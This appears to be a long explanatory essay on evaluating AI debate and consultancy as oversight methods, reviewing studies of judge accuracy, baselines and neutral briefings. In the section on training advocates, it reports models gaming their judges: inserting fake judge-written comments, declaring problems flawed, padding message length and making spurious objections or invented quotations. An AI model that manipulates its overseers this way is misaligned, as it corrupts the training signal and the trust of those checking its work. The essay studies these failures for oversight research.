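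In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together and can compare them, but neither consultant has seen the other's. Debate adds the chance to reply. In this experiment, each debater gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then read it and gave a second speech.

| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | One case, for an answer drawn at random | 68% |
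| Ensembled consultancy | Each case separately, with the results averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, with no replies | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases, with a reply from each side | 77% |

Debate led assigned consultancy by nine points and double consultancy by two. Most of debate's advantage here came from giving the judge both cases, which is consistent with the objection, and at most two points came from the replies.

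Even those two points may have little to do with rebuttal. Comparing debate with double consultancy isolates the effect of rebuttal only if both use the same advocates. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters to win debates and their consultants to persuade a judge alone, so the difference also includes the effect of training. They checked this with one-turn debates, which have the same format as double consultancy because nobody can reply. Judges were as accurate after one turn as after two. In the later stages of training, judges were also generally more accurate with debate-trained advocates than with consultancy-trained ones, even though neither kind could reply. This suggests that the remaining gap comes from training.

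The two kinds of training had different effects on how much the advocates quoted from the story. By the end of training, the debaters quoted 96% more words than at the start, while the consultants quoted 70% fewer, a drop at the edge of statistical significance. Nearly all the quoted material in the consultants' second speeches repeated their first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that unsupported assertion works less well when the judge can compare it with a better-supported case. An opponent may therefore improve a speech even without answering it, because the speaker was trained against a competing case.

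The replies may have contributed so little because the debaters were poor at refuting each other, or because the judge ignored good refutations. The transcripts contain many accusations of misreading, but an eight-billion-parameter model is a weak debater by current standards. Debate may also matter more on difficult questions. Arnesen and colleagues separated the questions by whether the model would have chosen to defend the right answer. When it would have, judges scored 82.5% with debate and 82.2% with double consultancy. When it would not have, they scored 65.7% with debate and 62.0% with double consultancy.

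The judge can also make consultancy look weak. Before any extra training, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Arnesen and colleagues retrained it on human judges' verdicts to remove this bias, and told it that half of all consultants defend the wrong answer. They note that the GPT-4-Turbo judge in Khan, Hughes and colleagues' experiments agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Some of debate's lead over consultancy in earlier work may therefore have come from judges' tendency to agree with the consultant.

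For the councillor considering a road charge, double consultancy would mean reading two separate leaflets. The opponent's leaflet could cite worse air in the South Bronx, and the supporter's would include a reply only if the supporter had anticipated the point. Arnesen and colleagues' evidence suggests that the second leaflet would help a good deal, and that letting the two writers answer each other would add little. But the answers to their questions were written in a story, and quotations could often settle them. Replies may matter more in a dispute over how to interpret conflicting studies.

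### Scoring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. If oversight is supposed to make AI systems honest, we should ask how much better an AI system does by telling the truth than by lying. Their measure, the *agent score difference*, compares two runs of the same question. In one run the AI agent argues for the true answer, and in the other it argues for the false one. Each time, the experimenter records how strongly the judge believes the answer that the agent defended:

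agent score difference = ln(belief in the truthful agent) − ln(belief in the lying agent)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the judge believes the truthful agent with probability 0.8 and the lying agent with probability 0.6, the score is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. A score of zero would mean that honesty and lying are rewarded equally, and a negative score that lying is rewarded more.

The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. But in a debate between identical debaters who speak at the same time, the transcript is the same whichever debater we treat as the agent. A judge who gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 must give the false one 0.2, so the difference in log probability is ln 0.8 − ln 0.2, or about 1.39. The truthful agent is equally believable in both examples, but the lying agent does far worse in the debate.

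The agent score difference requires no assumption about how often a consultant will lie. It compares the score a consultant would get by lying with the score it would get by telling the truth, which is also what matters if the judge's verdicts are used as a training signal. Assigned consultancy, by contrast, sets the rate of lying at half, while in open consultancy the rate depends on how current models behave.

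Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, as judge. They replaced the logarithms with a score based on squared errors, with a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the number of turns and speaking order. A single one-sided speech scored 1.23. A consultant whom the judge could question scored 0.28 to 0.37, well below the 1.24 for a judge who heard no argument.

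They concluded that questioning the consultant makes a judge easier to manipulate, which would be surprising, since questions are supposed to protect the judge. But the instructions also differed. Consultants were told that their sole goal was to convince the judge and that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct. Debaters and models giving single speeches were told to argue as well as they could for an assigned answer, whether or not they believed it, but were not told that incorrect arguments were acceptable. That difference may explain some of the gap, and the experiment is too small to settle the matter. It also measures how models behave when told to lie, and a model with its own reasons for lying may behave differently.

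The agent score difference needs an answer key, because someone has to say which run was the truthful one. Suppose the councillor gives the charge a probability of 0.8 after hearing its advocate and, in a separate run, gives rejecting it a probability of 0.6 after hearing the opponent. The gap is again 0.29, and the case for the charge was more convincing. We don't know whether the charge is the right answer, so we can't tell whether the method rewarded honesty or deception. The question of whether the toll is fair may not even have a right answer.

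### A critic against an open consultant

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) compares consultancy and debate without assigning any model an answer to defend. A strong model writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. In open consultancy, the strong model defends its solution. In debate, a critic also reads the solution, decides whether it agrees and explains why.

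The results use macro-F1 instead of accuracy. This measure scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions, counting both missed cases and false alarms, and averages the two scores. A judge who approves everything does poorly even if most solutions are correct, so macro-F1 avoids the problem that OpenTrust illustrates.

Debate beat open consultancy by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models. The other two differences were 1.4 and −0.2 points, small enough to be due to chance, although the tests could have missed a real gain of three to five points. Where debate helped, it mainly made judges less likely to approve wrong solutions. That error is the more important one to avoid in training, because approving a wrong solution teaches a model to produce more like it.

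So debate can beat a consultant that is free to argue for what it thinks is right. But one of the three leads was partly due to judge instructions that weakened the open consultancy baseline. On the programming problems, the judge's original instructions were to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through its own check. When the researchers removed these and some related instructions, consultancy's score rose by 8.2 points while debate's hardly changed, and debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

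Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at classifying solutions, and in the two pairings without a gain, the critic had essentially no advantage. Using a stronger judge in one of the pairings where debate had helped cut debate's lead from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge could find more of the errors alone.

The judge also had to check what the critic said. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe an example in *When does debate help a weak judge?* A programming problem asked for a tree, a kind of branching network, with a given total size. The proposed program tested for impossible totals, but its test was too lenient. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs, which worked, and approved the program. The critic pointed out that a tree with three nodes can't have a total below 5, but the program would accept a total of 3. The judge worked through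 that case, confirmed the error and rejected the program.

In another case, a critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge, a small open model called gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks, wrongly credited the program with a special rule for zero, and approved it. Elasky and colleagues attribute the error to the judge treating the criticism as testimony to be reconciled with other testimony instead of testing it against the code. When this judge reached correct verdicts, it had checked the solution itself 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time with one.

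Removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first message reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94–99% of cases. Responding to the other side may still help, because the critic's first message was already a response to a specific solution, which no message in double consultancy is. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round and three in 2024, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found none between two turns and four.

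Adding a second consultant did not help judges as the critic did. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a preliminary test on programming problems in which another consultant, with its own solution and defence, did not detectably improve the larger judge and made the smaller one worse. Arnesen and colleagues' judges had gained from a second case, but their two consultants always defended opposite answers. In the programming test, both consultants could propose the same wrong solution, and neither had any reason to look for errors in the other's.

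### What happens when the advocate learns

Roger's argument depends on what a consultant learns when training rewards it for persuading the judge. No test of open consultancy so far has included such training, but the experiment on mathematics problems that Kenton and colleagues reported in August 2026 used it. The version without a critic, in which the solver's marks kept rising while its accuracy fell, is close to open consultancy. The solver writes a solution with an answer it chooses itself, a weaker judge decides eight separate times whether the answer is right, and the solver's reward is the share of favourable verdicts.

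The solver first became better at mathematics, then learned to exploit the judge by declaring problems flawed, using authoritative language and inserting comments written as if by the judge. These fake comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Roger's premise no longer held, because an advocate that could pose as the judge didn't need the right answer to be convincing.

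In the debate version, a critic replies to each solution and receives the rest of the reward after the solver's share. The same model plays both roles and learns from both. With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept agreeing with the true answers for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

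The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

Slower learning may explain part of the stability. To keep training with two players stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that learns more slowly will also take longer to discover how to exploit the judge. But the critic's training does seem to matter, because in preliminary runs with a critic that did not learn alongside the solver, debate did no better than the version without a critic.

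Letting the solver reply to the critic made no difference with the standard judge. It helped when the team weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. A reply then kept the judge reliable for longer and made the solver more accurate. Of all the experiments here, this one gives the clearest evidence that a further exchange can help. However, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver answered with accusations in capital letters.

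The training reward also, in effect, assigned a side to a critic that was allowed to agree. Kenton and colleagues' standard instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, because conceding earned no reward.

Debate avoided one kind of exploitation partly because the team used word limits to prevent another. In early runs without a limit, the critic's messages grew longer until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They also cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who trained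 debaters on easier mathematics problems and found that the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

The team had an answer key, so they could confirm that the word limits had worked. Without one, they couldn't tell from the win rate alone whether a critic that wins nearly every exchange about road charges is exploiting a preference for long messages or facing a series of bad proposals.

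## What does a judge with no arguments tell us?

Comparing debate with consultancy can't show whether the judge needed to hear any arguments. To find that out, experimenters need an unaided verdict, which reflects the judge's knowledge, false beliefs and luck in guessing.

A judge's score without arguments does not show whether they are guessing or hold a mix of true and false beliefs. Suppose a group of judges knows the answers to 30 of 100 two-answer questions, is confidently wrong about another 30 and guesses the remaining 40. They will get about 50 right, the same as a group that guesses every time. But a debate would have to overturn false beliefs in the first group and only supply information in the second. Something like this happened in the main debate group of Carro and colleagues, where 41% of people were right at first, slightly below what guessing would give. Accuracy differed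 sharply with people's general beliefs about the topic. Of the 47 people with a true belief, 29 were right (62%), compared with 9 of the 45 with a false one (20%).

A judge can also lean towards one verdict whatever the question. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject proposed solutions before reading any arguments, unlike the two other AI judges that benefited from debate. Debate helped Opus 4.5 mainly by getting it to accept more correct solutions, and helped the other two mainly by getting them to reject more incorrect ones.

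"Unaided" can also mean either solving a problem alone or checking a proposed solution without hearing arguments. Another judge in those experiments, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles on its own. In the debates it only had to check someone else's solution, so the 12.5% measures how hard the puzzles are and can't serve as a baseline for its verdicts. The fair comparison is with a judge who sees the puzzle and the proposed solution but no defence or criticism.

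### When is an unaided judge hard to beat?

A judge who hears arguments can easily outperform an unaided judge when the advocates have evidence that the judge lacks. The hidden-story experiments in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* show how large a gain that evidence alone can produce.

| What the judge had | AI judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
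| A consultant with an assigned side | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | 89% (from an earlier study) |

Khan and colleagues included the first row to check whether the AI judges had seen the stories in training. Their score of 48% suggests they had not. People scored 60% without the story, presumably because the wording of the answers gave some clues.

Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 28 points over judging with no arguments, and an assigned consultant alone raised it by 18, so most of the gain came from hearing someone who had read the story.

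Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call this the weak baseline problem. They think it also affects experiments that don't hide a text from the judge, because there is no obvious way to adjust for how much information or intelligence each method gives the judge. One partial remedy is to add a comparison judge who can read the source. When Kenton and colleagues did this, debate did no better than letting the judge read the text. Likewise, a councillor who has time to read the New York studies might do better to read them than a debate about them.

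An unaided judge is much harder to beat when it already knows the answer, like the AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment, which started at around 85% accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training partly explains debate's mixed results when nothing was hidden from the judge, because developers tune models to do well on tests that ask questions directly, which gives models far more practice at answering questions than at judging debates. If they are right, training models to judge would improve debate's results relative to the unaided condition.

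Even if unaided judges score well, their verdicts may be a poor way to train AI systems. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that a judge who ignores the arguments rewards an AI system for saying whatever the judge already believes. This encourages honesty only where the judge is right.

### The first debates had a well-informed baseline

In the early experiments where short debates brought no benefit, judges who saw no arguments still had a good deal of help. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. They paid 14 writers to argue for a right or wrong answer in up to 500 characters and to pick one to three short supporting quotations. Each of 194 online workers then had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. Some saw only the story, some also saw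 the quotations for both answers, and some saw the arguments too.

Quotations helped workers answer correctly, but adding arguments to the quotations did not help further. On about half of the questions, both hurried and careful readers had found the wrong answer tempting in earlier tests. Workers got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations and 71.7% with the quotations and the arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

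Parrish and colleagues thought judges might need to see rebuttals, since neither writer had answered the other. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they hired ten writers to produce counter-arguments and kept the better 16 of 32 judges, who had up to five minutes for each judgment. Without arguments, the judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17% and undecided otherwise. With opening arguments they were right 72.8% of the time, and after the counter-arguments 72.2%, and they were wrong about 20% of the time in both cases. None of these differences was statistically significant.

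The team also changed the payments so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, rather than 60%. Judges were then wrong about 13% or 14% of the time, with or without arguments. Any harm from the arguments seems to have been limited to judges who had little reason to abstain when unsure.

These experiments tested only what the written arguments added, because the comparison group could search the story and had the evidence that both writers had chosen. The results therefore do not show that debate fails to improve on unaided judgment. In the later hidden-story experiments, judges received quotations and arguments together, so much of any benefit may have come from the quotations.

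Parrish and colleagues also noticed that writers defending the wrong answer were at a clear disadvantage when the story settled the question. On questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, the two arguments were more evenly matched, and some of the team thought both answers were defensible. Whether a toll is fair is more like a question of interpretation.

### Asking the same judge twice

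Experimenters can collect unaided verdicts from a separate group, or ask each judge before and after the arguments. With a separate group, they learn only the totals. If 40 of 100 councillors favour the road charge unaided and 60 of another 100 favour it after a debate, the debate might have moved 20 towards the charge and none away, or 35 towards it and 15 away.

Asking the same people twice would tell these apart. Carro and colleagues chose this method so that they could count judges who corrected an error separately from those who were talked into one. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) studied people who received advice from several AI systems on 50 prediction tasks. It also relied on participants' first answers to measure how often they switched to the AI's answer and how often they kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

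However, asking judges for an answer first may change the answer they give later. People who have stated a view may feel bound to defend it. They may also guess that the experimenter wants to see whether they change their minds, and either go along with this or resist it. A second attempt might also improve an answer even with nothing in between. Parrish and colleagues' no-argument judges provide some evidence against this last worry, since they also judged twice and were right 74.8% of the time on both occasions.

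There is better evidence that giving an early answer makes people stick to it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and Lungren, 2022) reports an experiment in which veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI tool. Some saw the AI's findings at the start, and others had to record a provisional decision first. Those who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful.

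Some designers ask people for their own answer first because they expect it to change behaviour. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), people solved brain teasers with help from ChatGPT, and one group had the option of answering alone first. The researchers offered this option to encourage more careful thought. In a debate experiment, asking judges to answer first would be part of the treatment as well as a measurement.

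None of the debate experiments described so far randomly varied whether people answered first, so the size of the effect on debate verdicts is unknown. If judges behave like the radiologists, before-and-after studies will underestimate how far arguments move people. They might also make debate look better than it is compared with consultancy. A debate always includes a case for the judge's first answer, which gives a committed judge a reason to keep it, while a consultant arguing for the other side gives no such reason. This could partly explain why judges kept more of their right answers after debates, but it would also predict that they kept more of their wrong ones, and the evidence for that is weak.

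With AI judges, experimenters can ask a model for an unaided verdict, then show the debate to a fresh copy that has no memory of answering. This gives them a verdict with and without the debate for every question, and largely avoids committing the judge to its first answer.

### A model that is right three times in four

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can improve on the answers of an AI model that they know is usually right. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model, GPT-3.5, had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

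Participants first answered unaided and estimated how likely they were to be right. Half then read arguments the model had written for both answers, much like a debate with one speech per side. All participants could then question the model for as long as they liked before answering again.

Without help, people were right 55% of the time, or 60% on questions where they said they were not just guessing. After talking to the model, people who had not seen the two arguments were right 69% of the time, and people who had seen them were right 73% of the time. The difference between these two groups could easily be chance. Someone who accepted the model's original answers would have scored 75%, significantly better than the group without the arguments.

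People fell short because they lost more correct answers than they gained by departing from the model's answer. Participants ended up right in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong, but wrong in roughly 100 of the 576 cases where it had been right. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in its replies or used the replies to piece together the answer. The remaining 12 included apparent slips and lucky outcomes.

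When the model was wrong, people who read both arguments were more accurate than those who did not. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general. Oversight matters most when the model is wrong, and the accuracy gain there matches Kenton and colleagues' finding that AI judges caught more of a model's errors in open debate than in open consultancy. The gain is still tentative, because Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance and a related planned test found no clear effect.

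The second study gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read an answer from GPT-4 that was again right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could investigate to check its answer. People with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Neither group saw a debate, so the result is not evidence against debate.

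More worryingly, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Many took the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. One participant who struggled with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The second wave of participants earned $15 for each correct answer, and their confidence in wrong answers rose too.

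Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their individual scores varied far more. Two of the ten, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people in the main study, while two others, at 50% and 58%, did worse than nearly everyone in it. Perhaps seeing the AI's answer lowered the best researchers' scores and raised the worst researchers' scores. A separately recruited group of ten is too small to establish that, but their results show that an unaided average can hide large differences between judges.

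### Accepting the AI's own answer

The published version of the paper, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), begins by reanalyzing an influential 2022 experiment led by Samuel Bowman. In it, people who talked to an AI model did better on difficult questions than either people or the model alone, which seemed to show that people could tell good answers from bad. Recchia and colleagues found that on general-knowledge questions, people who ended up right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. Accuracy was highest when people had sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

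They suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right, and a person knows the answers to 10 of the 25 it gets wrong. Together they score 85 without the person evaluating any arguments. The gain disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because harder questions would also produce longer conversations and more errors. The pattern did not appear on questions about long stories, where few people would have known the answer beforehand.

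This implies a further baseline, which is a judge who accepts whatever answer the AI gives when asked directly. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' OpenTrust is the same idea. Where there is an answer key, this baseline is easy to compute because it is just the AI's own accuracy. If a method beats unaided judgment but not this baseline, as talking to GPT-3.5 did, it has made judges more accurate, but they would have done better still by accepting the AI's direct answers.

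Blind deference provides no oversight, so a method that scores below it overall could still be worth using if it catches the most damaging errors. Recchia and colleagues recommend testing against open consultancy, but caution that their results cover only simple methods and provide little evidence about longer debates.

The accuracy of deferring to the model can't be measured on a contested question, because there is no agreed answer to check against. An experimenter can still ask the model, before assigning it a side, whether the city should charge drivers, and count how often verdicts in each condition match its answer. Suppose that councillors agree with the model half the time unaided and 85% of the time after debates that gave both sides equal space. The debates have then moved them towards the model's view. The model may have had the better case, or it may argue more skilfully for the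 side it favours. If the match were close to 100%, the debates would have added little to asking the model directly, because accuracy can differ by no more than the share of verdicts that differ.

The comparison also needs a stable answer from the model. GPT-3.5 sometimes contradicted its earlier answers on questions of law and grammar, and answers to a question about road charges could depend more on the wording. Judges may also know or guess the model's answer before any debate begins, and Recchia and colleagues call the resulting influence an *implicit consultancy effect*. For example, a councillor who has heard that AI systems answer in favour of congestion charges is not judging entirely unaided.

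If the councillor deferred to the model on whether the toll is fair, they would be adopting whatever values its training gave it. The councillor's unaided verdict may rest on ignorance of who pays, which a debate could correct. But unlike a guess about traffic speeds, it may also express how much the councillor thinks a poorer driver's $9 should count against a faster trip for someone else. An experimenter who treats every move away from that verdict as a correction is assuming that the councillor's values were wrong.

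## What does a neutral briefing control for, and can it be neutral?

A neutral briefing helps separate the effect of a debate's information from the effect of its arguments. Suppose that 40 of 100 councillors favour the road charge unaided, 60 of another 100 favour it after a debate, and 60 of a third 100 favour it after reading a plain summary of the same studies. The simplest explanation is that the councillors responded to the facts about traffic and air, and that the debaters' arguments made no difference. If only 40 of the briefing group had favoured the charge, the facts alone could not explain the higher support after the debate.

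If briefing and debate tie in an experiment with 100 people in each group, the true difference could still be about 14 percentage points in either direction. Experimenters could conclude only that they detected no added benefit from the contest between debaters.

### Matching a briefing to a debate

One way to give the briefing and the debate the same facts is to write the briefing from the finished debate, keeping every factual statement and dropping the advocacy. The councillor's briefing would then include the gain in traffic speeds, its later decline and both findings on the South Bronx. But this briefing would benefit from the debaters' research, because the opponent of the charge was the one with a reason to look for the decline. Finding such facts is a large part of what debate's supporters expect it to do.

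Alternatively, the experimenter can give a separate writer the same documents as the debaters and let the writer choose what to include. This is a fairer test of debate as a whole, but if debate does better, the experimenter can't tell whether the debaters picked better facts or used the same facts better.

A false claim that one debater makes and the other corrects is hard to handle neutrally in a briefing. A writer who leaves out the claim has done some of the judge's work, but including both the claim and the correction reproduces part of the debate.

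The length of a briefing matters too, both in total and for each side. In their single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues found that every ten extra words of argument for an answer raised the share of workers choosing it by about 1.2 percentage points. Each extra quotation raised it by 4.2 points when workers also saw arguments and by 2.8 points when they saw only the story and the quotations. So the amount of material on each side can affect verdicts even without arguments.

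People may spend different amounts of time on two texts of equal length, or skip parts of one. In Parrish and colleagues' study, workers took a median of 54 seconds with the quotations alone and 57 seconds with the arguments added, which suggests that many barely read the arguments. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. An experimenter who matches only the word count might be comparing a briefing that people read with a debate that they skimmed.

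The same AI model should write both the debate and the briefing, and readers should be given the same description of where each came from. Otherwise a councillor might trust the briefing more just because it came from the city's research office rather than a pair of chatbots. Removing the labels may not be enough. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) hid the sources of the documents they gave people for checking claims, but participants still tried to work out how reliable the sources were.

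Some differences between a debate and a neutral briefing can't be removed without turning the debate into something else. Readers know that debaters want to win and can discount what they say, but they have less reason to distrust a briefing. Debaters can also repeat the point they think decisive, whereas a briefing writer who did so would be taking a position on which point matters most. And many rebuttals are arguments rather than facts. For example, "A 10% gain is still a gain" interprets a number both sides accept, and it's hard to include in a briefing without seeming to endorse it.

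### An early experiment with five conditions

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) comes close to comparing all four conditions, although it studies fact-checking, not AI debate. Its 80 participants, 16 in each of five conditions, each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. People had written the claims from Wikipedia with the aim of fooling others. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

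One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had picked for each claim. A third read a short explanation by GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, of whether the claim was true. A fourth read two explanations by the same model, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The last group saw both the paragraphs and the single explanation. Si and colleagues gave the model the same ten paragraphs for each claim, so the underlying sources were well matched.

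| What people saw | All claims | Claims the AI's single explanation got right | Claims it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| One AI explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| AI arguments for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one AI explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

The two approximate figures are averages of the columns to their right, weighted by how often the single explanation was correct (78%).

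People were almost equally accurate overall with passages and with a single explanation, but for different reasons. They mostly accepted the explanation, which helped when it was right but made them less accurate than guessing when it was wrong. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages.

Arguments for both sides made people less likely to accept the AI's mistakes, but also reduced the benefit people got when the AI was right. On these figures, people are more accurate with the single explanation if the AI is right more than 60% of the time, and with arguments for both sides if it is right less often. Kenton and colleagues found the same trade-off between open consultancy and open debate.

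The comparison between two-sided arguments and passages is the closest to debate against a neutral briefing. People shown the arguments scored six points lower than those shown the passages where the AI's single explanation had been right, and two points higher where it had been wrong. Chance could explain either gap. Si and colleagues concluded that arguing both sides did not significantly improve on the passages. But with 16 people per group and results that varied as much as theirs did, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 15 points where the explanation had been right and 25 where it had been wrong, so it could easily have missed a useful benefit from argument.

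After reading the two-sided arguments, people said they went with whichever side seemed more convincing about 42% of the time. About 27% of the time, they said the two sides had ended up agreeing, because GPT-3.5 often failed to argue for the answer it had been told to defend. When it did argue for a falsehood, it sometimes invented support. For example, it defended the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager "according to the evidence from Wikipedia", but cited the same source on the other side to rank him fifth. A reader who could not see the source had no way to choose between the two rankings. In a full debate, the second side could have challenged the first to quote the source.

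None of the five conditions was a neutral briefing. The single explanation gave a verdict that the model had chosen, which makes it a form of open consultancy. The passages did not argue for a verdict, but they were search results that nobody had organised or checked for gaps, and they ran to almost 1,900 words per claim. They lacked some of the necessary evidence for 18.5% of the claims. A short summary might have been as quick to read as the explanation while leaving the verdict to the reader. It might also have introduced errors, since GPT-3.5 drew the wrong conclusion from these passages 22% of the time.

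The last row of the table shows that when the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanation alongside the passages were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw only the passages. The groups were too small to be sure of the difference, but it suggests that ending a briefing with a recommendation could undo some of the benefit of its evidence.

### Has anyone tested debate against an AI-written briefing?

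No published study appears to have compared AI debate with a neutral AI-written summary of the same evidence. Carro and colleagues, who ran the newest experiment with human judges, and Rahman and colleagues both compared debate only with consultancy and with people's own first answers. The closest human equivalents are experiments on court procedure that compared rival lawyers with a neutral investigator.

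*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) later refined parts of what Si and colleagues found. It confirms that explanations make people more likely to accept an AI model's answer, right or wrong. People who read an explanation were also less likely to ask the model a follow-up question.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, got a more encouraging result with a newer model, GPT-5. They gave people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, chosen so that the AI was right on 60% of them. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while those who also read its explanations scored 72.5%. The explanations also helped people recover from the AI's errors, raising the recovery rate from 27.5% to 47.5%. On visual puzzles, explanations by an older model brought no such benefit.

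One plausible reason for the contrast with Si and colleagues' experiment is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. A reader can check each step of the explanation against the question, while someone reading about Joe Torre's record would need the source to do that. If this is right, a summary of the evidence will help most when readers would otherwise have nothing to check an argument against.

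The study by Warren and colleagues shows that people will use evidence when it is available. They gave 208 people an AI model's verdicts on eight claims each, with two evidence documents a click away. Participants named the documents as their most useful source of information in every condition, with or without an explanation. But everyone had access to them, so the study can't show how much the documents improved accuracy. In a pilot, some people with unlimited time read the documents so closely that they ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers then set a five-minute limit and asked participants to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. How much people rely on evidence appears to depend on how long they have to read it and what they are asked to decide.

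Other researchers have used neutral briefings without testing them. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), every participant read a short, neutral introduction to a policy before giving a first opinion. That makes sense for a study of what happens afterwards, but because nobody gave an unaided opinion, the effect of the introduction is unknown.

### What would make a briefing neutral?

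A text can influence people without openly arguing for anything. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which about 2,000 people saw a mock page of search results on one of four debated issues. Some pages included an AI summary emphasising benefits, some had one emphasising harms, and the rest had none. The summaries changed people's attitudes, what they intended to do and which policies they supported.

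Neutral wording isn't enough to make a briefing neutral. *Can AI Debias the News* (2026) tested AI rewrites of liberal-slanted news on conservative readers. Replacing emotive words with milder ones had no detectable effect on how biased or trustworthy readers found the news, but changing how the story presented the issue did. A writer therefore needs some standard for choosing and arranging material, and there are several.

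The simplest standard of neutrality is *equal space*, which gives each side the same number of words. Anyone can check it, and it avoids the advantage that Parrish and colleagues found for the side with more text. But it can make lopsided evidence look balanced. For example, Cook and colleagues found faster traffic outside New York's toll zone, so a briefing that gave equal space to the fear of congestion there would make a councillor think the question is more open than it is.

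Allocating *space in proportion to the evidence* corrects this, but someone must first weigh the evidence, which is the judge's job. On air quality, a writer might give most of the space to the health department because it examined a wider area, or divide the space evenly among three competent research teams. Either choice favours a conclusion. On whether the toll is fair, there may be no body of evidence on which to base the proportions.

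A third standard is *coverage of all serious views*. Whether to charge drivers has more than two answers, since some residents might support a charge only with a discount for low earners, or only if the money goes to buses. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) discuss an existing measure of coverage, which scores an AI model's reply by the share of mainstream perspectives it includes. They object that adding a perspective can only raise the score, even if the reply becomes too long to read. Somebody has to decide what to leave out, as Wikipedia's editors do with fringe theories.

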